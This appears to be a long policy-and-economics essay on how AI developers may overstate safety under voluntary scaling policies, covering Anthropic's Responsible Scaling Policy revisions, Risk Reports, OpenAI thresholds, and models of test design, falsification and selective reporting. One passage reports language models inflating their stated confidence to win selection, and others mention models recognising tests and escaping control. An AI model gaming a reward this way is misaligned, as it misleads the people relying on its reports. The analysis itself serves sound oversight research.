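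Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading AI company would significantly slow its development because of such a policy. If his colleagues agreed, a declared crossing wouldn't have led to a pause. They still felt under pressure to avoid declaring a crossing, probably because Anthropic would then have had to break or rewrite a well-known promise at a very bad time. The harm to a company from declaring, *D*, can therefore be large even if nobody expects the company to carry out the formal penalty.

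### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The table sets out the main changes.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses an escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft by states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
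| Ability to do AI research | Two thresholds: replacing an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating progress | One threshold, at dramatic acceleration |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Required safeguards for later capability levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |
| Public assessment | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

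The ASL-3 safeguards stayed in place. Anthropic's main argument for the change was that pausing while competitors continued might make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a model that crosses the new research threshold if it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or every competitor with such a model can make that argument.

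These conditions add new judgements that can be biased. A company that wants to proceed can now admit that its model is very capable and still justify proceeding by concluding that a rival is close behind, or that the evidence for its rivals' safeguards is weak. Anthropic makes both judgements itself and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

The old escape clause had a similar weakness. In the original policy, it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened it so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out that using the clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its model added little to the risk rivals already posed, even if it added a lot.

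A developer's argument that its model adds little risk because a competitor's model is just as dangerous is particularly hard to check. Suppose Anthropic's model would make a biological attack noticeably easier. The added risk is small if a competitor's model offers the same help and large if it doesn't, so a reviewer would need to test the competitor's models as well as Anthropic's, including any the competitor hasn't released. Anthropic has an incentive to overstate what the competitor's model can do, and the competitor has no reason to help with the comparison.

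Version 3.0 keeps the argument from added risk but makes its use more visible. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and proceeds partly because it adds little to that risk, it must say so in the Risk Report and compare itself with its competitors. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic therefore has some reason to argue that the overall risk is low, since it would then avoid these requirements.

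Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They warmed to it after a closer look. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it won't keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the new reports.

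Other critics see the rewrite as a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including the loss of the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Some of the anger comes from people who thought the commitment was binding. A company that can rewrite its policy whenever it becomes inconvenient has arguably not committed to much. Karnofsky replies that the revision took a year of hard work, so the old text did create some friction. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

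### Risk Reports as self-assessment

Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more honest than the assessments they replaced. In his view, a safety case is meant to show that a developer has met a standard, whereas a Risk Report only has to describe the risk, whether high or low. Under the old policy, he writes, the drafters would have had to keep arguing that models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough.

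The contrast is less sharp in practice. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is built around eight claims, all reassuring, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that expected harm from known problems is low, and that the company has thought of enough ways things could go wrong. This looks much like a safety case. Anthropic may believe that the risk is low, and the chapter discusses its limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company thinks. But customers, investors and legislators can read the report, so dropping the pause did not remove every reason to sound reassuring.

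Anthropic's own experts write the reports, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve them. Outside review is compulsory if a report covers models past the AI research threshold and its public version omits too much for readers to properly assess the conclusions. The company or its trust decides whether both conditions hold. Since version 3.2, the trust can also require a review itself. Williams and Freund, writing before that change, concluded that Anthropic would be evaluating its own work for the time being.

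Karnofsky's defence is that outside review is new and risky for a company. A reviewer who has seen confidential material can criticise the company in public, and the company can't easily answer without revealing that material. He still thinks the threshold for compulsory review should be somewhat lower. He also expects outsiders to compare different companies' reports, which could press the worse ones to improve.

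Anthropic also grades itself on its Roadmap goals. In February 2026, it set a goal of being able, by January 2027, to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met this goal in October. This supports Karnofsky's view that ambitious but achievable goals get things done. However, Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and announced the result.

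### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic revised version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 reworded the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report and to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance would have seen it.

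Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also revised the threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.4, crossing it requires either that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible main reason. The normal rate is whichever is faster, the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

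Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubled progress would then bring about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Version 3.1 clarified that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. Under version 3.4, AI tools that only make up for a slowdown elsewhere don't count either, even if progress would have been far slower without them.

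Anthropic says that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that this has been difficult to define. That seems reasonable, since AI that keeps progress steady is less alarming than AI that accelerates it. But the company ruled out readings under which it would have crossed the threshold sooner, at a time when its models were doing more and more of its research.

In an early version of the prospectus for its stock market flotation, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in an amendment of 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. The day before, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that the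 model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The timing fits Karnofsky's account. When crossing a similar threshold could have meant a pause of years, Anthropic did not declare that its models had crossed it. It made such a declaration less than nine months after dropping the pause requirement. But its models had also become more capable in the meantime, and the definition of the threshold had changed twice.

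The flotation also changed the incentives. A company that hides important facts from investors risks being sued. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group campaigning against the race to self-improving AI. He claims that Anthropic tells potential investors that self-improvement is its competitive advantage. Tegmark is a fierce critic, and the claim is his own. If he is right, Anthropic's declaration that it had crossed the threshold may also have attracted investors.

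### The height of the bar or the choice of judge

Karnofsky blames the pressure on Anthropic's assessments on how strict the requirements were, but one could equally blame the fact that Anthropic judged its own models. An outside body with no stake in the outcome would have had no reason to settle doubts in the company's favour, however expensive the safeguards were.

An outside judge would not have solved the whole problem. Anthropic would still have run many of the tests and supplied much of the evidence, so the pressure might have shifted to that work. An honest finding that a model had crossed a threshold would also have required safeguards the company couldn't build. Since the policy was voluntary, Anthropic could then have rewritten it, much as it did. To prevent that, the judge would have needed authority over the policy itself as well as over whether a model had crossed a threshold.

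Lowering the stakes doesn't guarantee an accurate self-assessment either. The testing organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to a private version and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was more open to that possibility than Anthropic was, even though Anthropic was no longer bound by a general promise to pause.

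This is only mild evidence that the choice of judge matters, because "plausible" is a weak word and two careful assessors can disagree about a threshold this hard to define. METR also isn't a complete outsider, since Karnofsky worked with it in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, although METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

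The problem seems to have come from combining strict requirements with self-assessment. The ASL-3 requirement was achievable and worked reasonably well even though Anthropic was assessing itself, perhaps because the company could accept an unfavorable result. At the higher levels it could not, and its self-assessments became much harder to trust.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for regulators who could block releases and internal training. Anthropic has also delayed training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. This suggests that a company can slow down without its old promise to pause, but six weeks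 is a short delay compared with the years that Karnofsky feared.

### OpenAI's findings against its own interest

OpenAI has several times reached conclusions that made more work for it. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. In September it designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month because of the model's behaviour in internal tests.

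These decisions are evidence that companies sometimes accept that a model has crossed a threshold, but they are weaker evidence about what a company would do if the stakes were very high. A developer that has the required safeguards can still release the model, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra within days of the Critical designation. The monitoring and the delays to its research were a real burden. But a Critical rating also shows security firms and governments that the model is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, a capability some of them want to buy.

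OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and by 17 November it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a headline on Techkoll. If the newer model replaced the shelved one, OpenAI lost perhaps several weeks of sales.

Outsiders also learn about crossings mainly when companies declare them. If a company wrongly persuaded itself that its model was below a threshold, it would publish an ordinary report saying so, and outsiders would have trouble telling that report from an accurate one. The number of public declarations is therefore weak evidence of how many crossings companies have failed to declare.

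OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety cases for frontier reinforcement learning runs would add an earlier approval step. Giving each of several senior managers a veto makes approval stricter without changing the standard of proof. If five managers each had a 20% chance of spotting and rejecting a weak case, and they judged independently, at least one would reject it 67% of the time. But they would have the same employer and read the same document, so the figure would probably be lower.

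Requiring approval for training also changes what the company stands to lose from a refusal. Before a run starts, a refusal delays the company and deprives it of whatever the run might have produced. Once the run is under way, the company has already spent heavily on computing, and managers may be reluctant to waste that money. The team writing the safety case would know this and would have a strong reason to make the case persuasive. OpenAI presents full safety cases as an aspiration, so it is too early to say how its managers would use their vetoes.

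### What it would take to measure the effect

The evidence from AI companies consists of one insider's testimony and a few individual decisions. None of it measures how much more a developer distorts its findings as the rules get stricter. Anthropic relaxed its rules, but so much else changed in the same year that nobody can isolate the effect.

Numerical thresholds might make distortion easier to detect. xAI has set a 50% limit on dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Staff have less room to interpret a percentage than a phrase like "dramatic acceleration", although they can still choose the test settings. If developers adjusted their models or tests to meet such a limit, many scores would fall just below it, much as New York's exam scores piled up just above the pass mark. But the exam study had 1.6 million results,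 while xAI releases only a few models a year, so several scores just under the limit could easily be a coincidence or the result of honest work to meet it.

It would be more practical to give a company's own staff and outside evaluators the same test records and ask both how likely it is that the model has crossed a threshold. Researchers could repeat this across companies and across thresholds with different consequences. If the staff's estimates fell further below the outsiders' as the consequences of crossing became more burdensome for the company, those consequences would be a likely cause of the gap. METR's review of Anthropic comes close to providing one such pair of judgements.

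## Setting the threshold when the reviewer expects falsified evidence

A reviewer that expects developers to overstate safety can compensate by raising the threshold. Suppose it wants to approve only sound systems, meaning those whose true safety is at least *b*. If it sets the formal threshold at *b*, developers whose systems fall up to *V*/*c* points short will overstate and pass. Raising the threshold to *b* + *V*/*c* makes the falsification range start at *b*, so the effective standard is *b*, as the reviewer intended.

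This example uses the bell-shaped spread of developers from earlier, with *V* = $100 million, *c* = $10 million a point and *b* = 50. With a threshold of 50, 34.1% of developers overstate and pass, all of them with unsound systems. Raising the threshold to 60 leaves that share unchanged, but all their systems are now sound, because a developer below 50 would have to spend more than $100 million to reach 60.

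The reviewer now approves exactly the right systems, even though the overstated share of its approvals has risen from 40.6% to 68.3%.

Because of this, sound developers between 50 and 60 exaggerate by 5.4 points on average, which costs them $54 million each, more than half of what approval is worth. They would benefit if falsification became harder. If *c* doubled to $20 million, a threshold of 55 would be enough, and average spending on exaggeration across all developers would fall from $18.4 million to $9.8 million.

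The rule also favors developers who exaggerate. A developer with a true score of 58 fails if it refuses to exaggerate, while one with a true score of 51 passes by doing so. New York's teachers inflated only 44% of the exam scores just below the cutoffs. If developers exaggerated at the same rate, a threshold of 60 would reject 56% of those between 50 and 60, or about 19% of all developers, even though their systems are sound.

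### When the scale has no room for a higher threshold

The reviewer can raise the threshold only to a level that tests can demonstrate. If the best available tests can't show more than 55, however safe the system is, the threshold can't go above 55. At that threshold, developers whose systems are between 45 and 50 still overstate their safety and pass.

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, worked out the best rule for this situation. In their model, a designer who shares the reviewer's goals announces how a test works. The developer can then secretly make its system look safer, at a cost that grows with the size of the change. The reviewer sees the test result and approves or refuses the system. One of their examples is the carmakers whose software reduced emissions only during tests.

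Their rule gives the best chance of approval only to systems that appear to meet an "operational standard" above *b*. If the scale extends far enough, this standard is the raised threshold of 60. If it doesn't, the standard is the top of the scale, here 55, and some developers that honestly report a lower value get a smaller chance of approval.

A developer at 49 would have to spend $60 million to overstate its result by six points, leaving $40 million of the $100 million that approval is worth. If an honest report of 49 has a 0.4 chance of approval, it is also worth $40 million on average, so the developer gains nothing by overstating. For a developer at 47, a 0.2 chance is enough. A developer at 45 gains nothing by overstating even if an honest report has no chance of approval, because reaching 55 would cost the full $100 million.

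The partial chance of approval deters overstatement because it gives the developer something to lose by exaggerating. With a hard cutoff, a developer at 49 gets nothing for telling the truth, so exaggerating gains it the full $40 million. The reviewer also does better with the partial chance, because it approves this unsound system 40% of the time instead of every time.

Sound developers with true scores between 50 and 55 still overstate them. A developer at 52 has a 0.7 chance of passing if it reports honestly, which is worth $70 million. If it pays to raise its reported score to 55, it passes for certain and is left with the same $70 million. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that an indifferent developer does what suits the reviewer, so this one overstates. The designer can also make the developer strictly prefer overstating by lowering the chance of passing with a reported score of 52.

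Perez-Richet and Skreta show that any optimal rule here makes some sound developers overstate, although in many problems of this kind a designer can do just as well with a rule under which everyone tells the truth. If the test guaranteed approval to everyone who appeared to be at 50, unsound developers wouldn't have to overstate as much to get it. Reserving guaranteed approval for those who appear to be at 55 means unsound developers have to overstate more, and sound developers can manage the difference.

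*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) finds that a more cautious rule is best when the scale is too short for a deterrent threshold and the reviewer wants to refuse practically every unsound system. This rule approves only top reports, and only some of the time. In the example, a report of 55 would pass with a chance of 0.5 and anything lower would fail. Overstating from 50 to 55 costs $50 million, exactly what that chance is worth, so no developer below 50 would try to reach 55.

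The table compares the rules. Shares are of all developers, half of whom have sound systems.

| Rule | Unsound but approved | Sound but refused | Overstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 50 | 34.1% | 0% | 34.1%, all unsound |
| Cutoff at 55 | 19.1% | 0% | 38.3%, half of them unsound |
| Certain approval at 55, partial chances below | 4.9% | 0% | 19.1%, all sound |
| Half chance at 55, none below | 0% | 25.0% | 19.1%, all sound |
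| Cutoff at 60, if tests could show it | 0% | 0% | 34.1%, all sound |

### What the partial chances depend on

The rule with partial chances is optimal only if the example meets several conditions. One is that understating from 50 to the bottom of the scale costs no more than overstating from 50 to 55, which costs $50 million. This assumption seems harmless, because it is easy to make a system look worse than it is. The rule is also optimal if developers can overstate but not understate.

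Systems at or above 45 must also be sound on average. In the example they average about 52, even counting every system above 55 as a 55. When overstating is cheaper, developers from further down the scale can afford it, and the average across this larger group may fall below 50. If each point cost only $5 million, the best rule would approve a report of 55 just 84% of the time. Sound developers would then sometimes fail, because guaranteed approval would attract too many very unsafe systems. If overstating cost nothing, the reviewer could not learn anything from any test.

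The most doubtful condition is that overstating in one large step costs no more than doing it in several small ones. A straight-line cost just meets this condition, but a cost per point that rises with the gap between the true and reported scores is probably more realistic and violates it. If the cost is $1 million times the square of the gap, the rule must give a developer at 49 a 0.64 chance of approval to deter it from reporting 55, and a developer at 50 gets a 0.75 chance. The developer at 49 can then spend $1 million to report 50 and gain $11 million. Partial chances of approval would therefore encourage many small exaggerations, whereas a cutoff at 60 would still work as before.

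The designer must also know how much approval is worth and what exaggeration costs. If approval is really worth $120 million, a cutoff at 60 has an effective standard of 48 and lets through unsound systems from 7.9% of developers. The partial chances do much worse because they become too small to deter anyone. Every developer between 43 and 50 overstates and passes, and the share of developers with unsound systems approved rises from 4.9% to 25.8%. This is a serious weakness because the value of approval varies so much from model to model.

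### Scientific journals

Scientific journals have a similar problem, because researchers can distort a result until it is striking enough to publish. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, studied a researcher who sees the true result and can then add bias to it, with a penalty that grows with the bias. An editor chooses how the chance of publication depends on the reported result. Readers have limited attention, so the editor wants to publish only results that would substantially change their decisions.

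The best publication rule closely resembles the one for approval. The editor raises the cutoff for guaranteed publication above the level that would be right if nobody manipulated results. Just below the new cutoff, the chance of publication rises linearly from zero to one, at a rate that leaves the researcher indifferent to adding bias. Some researchers still manipulate their results, and the journal publishes some honest results that aren't very interesting.

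However, the editor raises the cutoff by less than the full falsification range. Ignoring the cost of research, the best cutoff in the safety example would be between 50 and 60. If it were 57, honest developers between 47 and 50 would have up to a 0.3 chance of approval, and those between 50 and 57 would overstate their results.

The difference arises because readers of the journal take published numbers at face value. A higher cutoff keeps out more weak results, but it also makes researchers with good results exaggerate more, which misleads readers. Jagadeesan and Viviano find it worth tolerating a little manipulation because slightly biased results do much less harm than losing useful ones.

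Reviewers of AI systems seem to fall somewhere between the two models. They have to approve or refuse deployment, but they and others also use the safety case to decide which safeguards a system needs. The more they rely on its details, the less reviewers should raise the threshold, even if tests can show that a system meets the higher one.

### A middle grade that discourages cheating

The analysis so far assumes that the reviewer can't see falsification. Perez-Richet and Skreta also ask what the reviewer would gain if it could see exactly how the developer falsifies. If it could commit to refusing approval whenever it saw falsification, that would solve the problem. Without that commitment, it will still approve a system it thinks is probably sound, even if it knows the developer cheated. In that case, the test needs more than two grades.

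In an invented example with three grades, falsification is free, 30 of every 100 systems are sound, and the reviewer approves any system that is at least 50% likely to be sound. The top grade goes to 20 sound systems, the middle grade to 10 sound and 10 unsound systems, and the bottom grade to the other 60 unsound systems. Half the systems with the middle grade are sound, so they just meet the reviewer's threshold, and 40 systems pass in total.

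If the developer disguises any unsound systems as sound, more unsound systems receive the middle grade. The reviewer sees the falsification, concludes that fewer than half of the systems with that grade are sound, and refuses them all. The reviewer still trusts the top grade as long as the developer disguises no more than 30 unsound systems. If it disguises 30, 20 of them receive the top grade alongside the 20 sound ones, so 40 systems pass, the same number as without cheating.

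When every system is either safe or unsafe, the best test has a continuum of grades. It gives the reviewer at least half the benefit of knowing the truth, even if falsification is free. In a numerical analysis by Perez-Richet and Skreta, a test with three grades achieves at least 80% of what the best test does. They expect the idea to hold when detection is imperfect, but did not model that case. A reviewer of frontier AI sees only a few safety cases a year from each company, so it would struggle to estimate how often a developer falsifies. It would have to examine how the developer produced its evidence instead.

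### Accuracy scores beside a hard cutoff

A reviewer could also leave the cutoff alone and reward developers for accuracy. Developers would state the probability that their system is safe, and the reviewer would later compare these forecasts with what happened. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who cares only about the score does best by stating the probability they believe.

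Brier scoring no longer ensures honest reporting once approval depends on a cutoff. A developer that believes the probability is 50% but reports 52% worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.02², or 0.0004. If the cutoff is 52%, it gains approval in exchange for that small penalty. In general, a developer benefits from exaggerating by *d* to reach the cutoff whenever the value of passing exceeds the weight on the score times *d*². A heavier weight narrows the range in which developers exaggerate, but the reviewer must quadruple the weight to halve the range.

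In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved this result for AI agents that compete for selection by stating how confident they are. They also generated 50 cases with an agent's belief within 0.035 of the cutoff and calculated which report would benefit the agent most. With the cutoff alone, that report crossed the cutoff in 100% of the cases where an honest report fell short. Adding a Brier score reduced this to 28%. These figures are calculated for an agent that always chooses the most beneficial report, and the 28% depends on the weight they gave the Brier score.

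They also tested real language models. Six models searched the web for each of 200 queries, and a coordinator would use the two that reported the most confidence. When the models were told that selection would be rewarded, 95.8% of those that should have missed the cutoff claimed enough confidence to pass it. Adding a Brier score lowered that share to 51.6%. In a separate test, the models could look up the expected payoff of every possible report, and 75.3% crossed the cutoff despite the score. These models aren't companies, but the last result is weak evidence that a score may restrain developers less once they understand the incentives.

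The exaggeration almost disappeared when Zhou and colleagues cancelled out the benefit of being selected. With the same access to payoffs, only 2.1% of the models crossed the cutoff. To apply this to an AI developer, the regulator would have to charge it everything it gains from approval, and would have to estimate that gain very precisely. In simulations, a 5% error in the estimated benefit reduced the share of queries with the correct selection from 100% to about 15%. A more elaborate payment rule kept it at 46.5%.

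Checking only some reports causes a similar problem. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) considers a grader that gives people an accuracy score if it verifies them and otherwise grades them on what they claim. In the example it analyses, this simple combination makes people honest only if the grader verifies everyone.

An accuracy score can still help the reviewer approve the right systems if the reviewer also raises the cutoff above the true standard. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) shows that, with a squared penalty for inaccuracy, the cutoff should rise by the square root of the ratio of the approval benefit to the penalty weight. Developers whose systems fall between the standard and the cutoff then exaggerate to get approved. Those below the standard report truthfully, because the penalty for exaggerating enough to reach the cutoff would outweigh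 the benefit of approval.

### Limited release instead of a lottery

A regulator would struggle to defend a lottery that gives a model it considers unsafe a 40% chance of release. If the harm could be catastrophic, the regulator might reasonably refuse to run any lottery.

Perez-Richet and Skreta have a partial answer. In their model, *b* is the point where the benefits of release equal the expected harm, so a system at 49 is only slightly worse than one the reviewer would want to approve. Their rule gives these near misses the largest chances of approval. A regulator that rejects lotteries on principle and keeps a hard cutoff at 55 will approve about four times as many unsound systems, perhaps without realising it.

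But if even one wrong approval could be a disaster, the reviewer should prefer the rule that approves a report of 55 half the time and never approves a lower one. Compared with the rule that gives partial chances, it refuses sound systems from another 25% of developers and unsound systems from another 4.9%. It is therefore better if a wrong approval is more than about five times as bad as a wrong refusal, and a catastrophe could be thousands of times as bad. However, society goes without half of the sound systems under this rule.

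Limited release may be a better alternative to the lottery. The developer at 49 needs to receive something worth $40 million if it tells the truth. The reviewer could let it sell to a small group of vetted customers, or offer the model with its riskiest functions switched off. If limited release is worth 40% as much to the developer as full release but carries much less than 40% of the risk, it deters overstatement as well as the lottery does and is safer.

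This seems plausible for misuse by the public, since vetting would keep out most people who might attempt an attack. It works less well against theft of the model or a model that escapes its developer's control, because a release to a few customers could carry most of that risk. In those cases, the reviewer would do better to reward honesty with something other than access to the model, perhaps a faster review of the next version.

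*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models a more gradual form of approval, in which an AI provider's licence grows with the evidence up to a cap. In one simulation, the licence of a provider that followed the rules grew to the cap. In another, a provider combined several kinds of forbidden behaviour so that its evidence matched none of them exactly. A naive regulator licensed this provider, but when the rules also covered such mixtures, the provider did better by not applying. Regulators who grant licences by degree therefore still need to define carefully what counts as failing.

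### Whether a reviewer can keep to the rule

All these rules require the reviewer to make decisions it will later regret. With a cutoff at 60, it must refuse a developer that honestly reports a score of 55, even though it would like to approve the system. If developers expect it to relent, those with unsound systems will claim 55 too. Under a rule that gives lower scores a partial chance of approval, the reviewer must sometimes approve a system that reports 49, even though it knows the system falls short.

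Perez-Richet and Skreta avoid the difficulty with partial chances of approval by building them into the test. The tester makes the random draw and tells the reviewer only "approve" or "reject". The reviewer is willing to follow this advice because the systems that the test recommends are sound on average. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, when falsification is secret, a designer that can commit to the test gains nothing by also committing the reviewer to an approval rule.

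An outside evaluator could fill this role for AI, but the reviewer would have to accept knowing less, which conflicts with the current demand for openness. Under California's recommendations, verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings, so a regulator would know when a model had fallen just short. If it approved such a model and people died, it could hardly defend itself by pointing to the average quality of the models that pass.

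A simple raised threshold is much easier to defend, because a regulator can call it a safety margin. Companies whose safe systems fall short of the threshold will still press for exceptions, and a company that sets its own threshold can lower it. A law that fixed the threshold in advance would make it harder to give in to this pressure, but also harder to correct the threshold if the estimates of *V* and *c* were wrong.

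Partial chances also require the reviewer to limit each system to one draw. If a developer at 49 could reapply freely, its 0.4 chance would become 0.64 after two attempts and 0.92 after five. It could almost certainly get its unsound system approved without overstating.

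## Repeated testing and selective reporting

If developers could reapply freely, they could defeat an ordinary test as well as a lottery, because every safety test involves some luck. A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and its score also depends on which questions the testers ask and how they grade the answers. A developer that can try again without having to report its failures can get an unsafe system approved using only genuine results.

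### How genuine results mislead

Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A reviewer who sees only the passing run will think an unsafe system had only a 5% chance of producing that result.

Choosing among tests has a similar effect. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* gives the example of researchers who try four measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and so have an 18.5% chance of getting at least one false positive. A developer could also test ten slightly different versions of a model and release the one that did best. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that collects eight outcome measures and reports only the two that worked, and another that runs three trials and publishes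 only one.

Researchers can also keep collecting data when a result is disappointing and stop once it looks good. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* describes this practice as common in basic research. If they check the data at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% test each time, their chance of a false positive rises to about 14%.

Even a single set of answers can be scored in more than one way. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether the software built around a model makes it less safe, and found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

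### When repeating a test pays

Let *a* be the chance that an unsafe system passes one run of the test, *k* the cost of a run and *V* the value of approval to the developer. A developer that repeats the test until the system passes expects to need 1/*a* runs, which cost *k*/*a*, so it expects to gain if *V* is greater than *k*/*a*. If the runs are independent and the developer already knows the system is unsafe, a failure doesn't change this comparison. A developer that finds the first run worth paying for will therefore keep testing until the system passes.

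With *V* = $500 million and *k* = $10 million, the cutoff is *a* = 2%. The table also includes sound systems, assuming that test scores follow a bell curve and that sound systems average 2.5 standard deviations higher.

| Chance that an unsafe system passes one run | Expected runs per pass, unsafe system | Expected profit from repeating | Chance that a sound system passes one run |
|---|---|---|---|
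| 5% | 20 | $300 million | 80% |
| 2.5% | 40 | $100 million | 71% |
| 1% | Developer doesn't try | None | 57% |

As the test gets stricter, the amount of hidden testing behind each pass therefore rises and then drops to zero. If developers are willing to hide their failures, halving *a* from 5% to 2.5% doesn't keep out any unsafe systems and only doubles what the developers spend on testing. A regulator that tightened the test this far and saw no improvement might conclude that strictness doesn't work, even though a slightly stricter test would have made repeated testing unprofitable.

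Sound developers also fail the stricter test more often. A sound developer that runs the test once and reports the result fails 20% of the time when *a* is 5% and 43% of the time when *a* is 1%. If it instead secretly repeats the test until it passes, it needs only 1.8 runs on average even at 1%, so the stricter test penalises honest developers much more than secretive ones.

The cutoff is *k*/*V*, so cheap tests are very hard to protect this way. If a run of an automated benchmark costs $10,000 and approval is worth $500 million, the reviewer would need a test that an unsafe system passes less than once in 50,000 runs. Rerunning the same benchmark on the same model usually gives a similar score, so repetition alone would help a developer less than the formula implies. To get a different score, the developer would usually have to vary the prompts, the grading or the model. Studies with human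 participants are harder to repeat in secret because they are slow and expensive.

### Weak candidates and a licence to profit

The same inequality determines who applies when each developer gets only one run. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) considers drug companies that know whether their drug works and can pay $10 million for a trial. The regulator approves 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones based on the trial. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by applying, so it stays out. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average, so it applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. If the regulator cuts the approval rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5%, these companies would again lose money on average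 and stop applying.

A looser standard therefore attracts more weak candidates and passes a larger share of those that apply. Bates and colleagues calculated how much a company could expect to gain by putting a placebo through simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval rules, assuming that trials cost $50 million.

| Rule | Chance that a placebo is approved | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
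|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, reputational damage and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, which all make bluffing less attractive.

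Bates and colleagues propose a contract that makes bluffing unprofitable. The company receives a licence to earn up to a limit that depends on the trial result. It can choose any formula for the limit, provided that the limit would average no more than the cost of the trial if the product were ineffective. The limit is therefore the cost of the trial multiplied by what statisticians call an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product doesn't work.

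Suppose a trial costs $10 million. A company that expects to earn $500 million would choose a licence that caps its earnings at that amount. The regulator grants this licence only for results that an ineffective product would produce 2% of the time. A company that expects to earn $100 million would choose a licence with that lower cap and face a 10% standard. The regulator doesn't need to know the size of either market. A company that understates its market gets an easier test, but it can't earn more than it claimed.

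They prove that only contracts of this type give the regulator the best guarantee when it knows nothing about how many applicants are bad. Any other contract can do harm if enough applicants are bad. An applicant with an effective product also loses little, because e-values tend to grow exponentially with the amount of data and the product soon reaches the limit of its market.

The contract works under repeated testing only if each repeat costs as much as the regulator thinks. If $9 million of the $10 million went on preparation and each run cost $1 million, an unsafe developer could obtain the $500 million licence after an average of 50 hidden runs, for an average total of $59 million. Bates and colleagues also describe a version with several rounds, in which the company may stop whenever it likes, but the result of every round counts.

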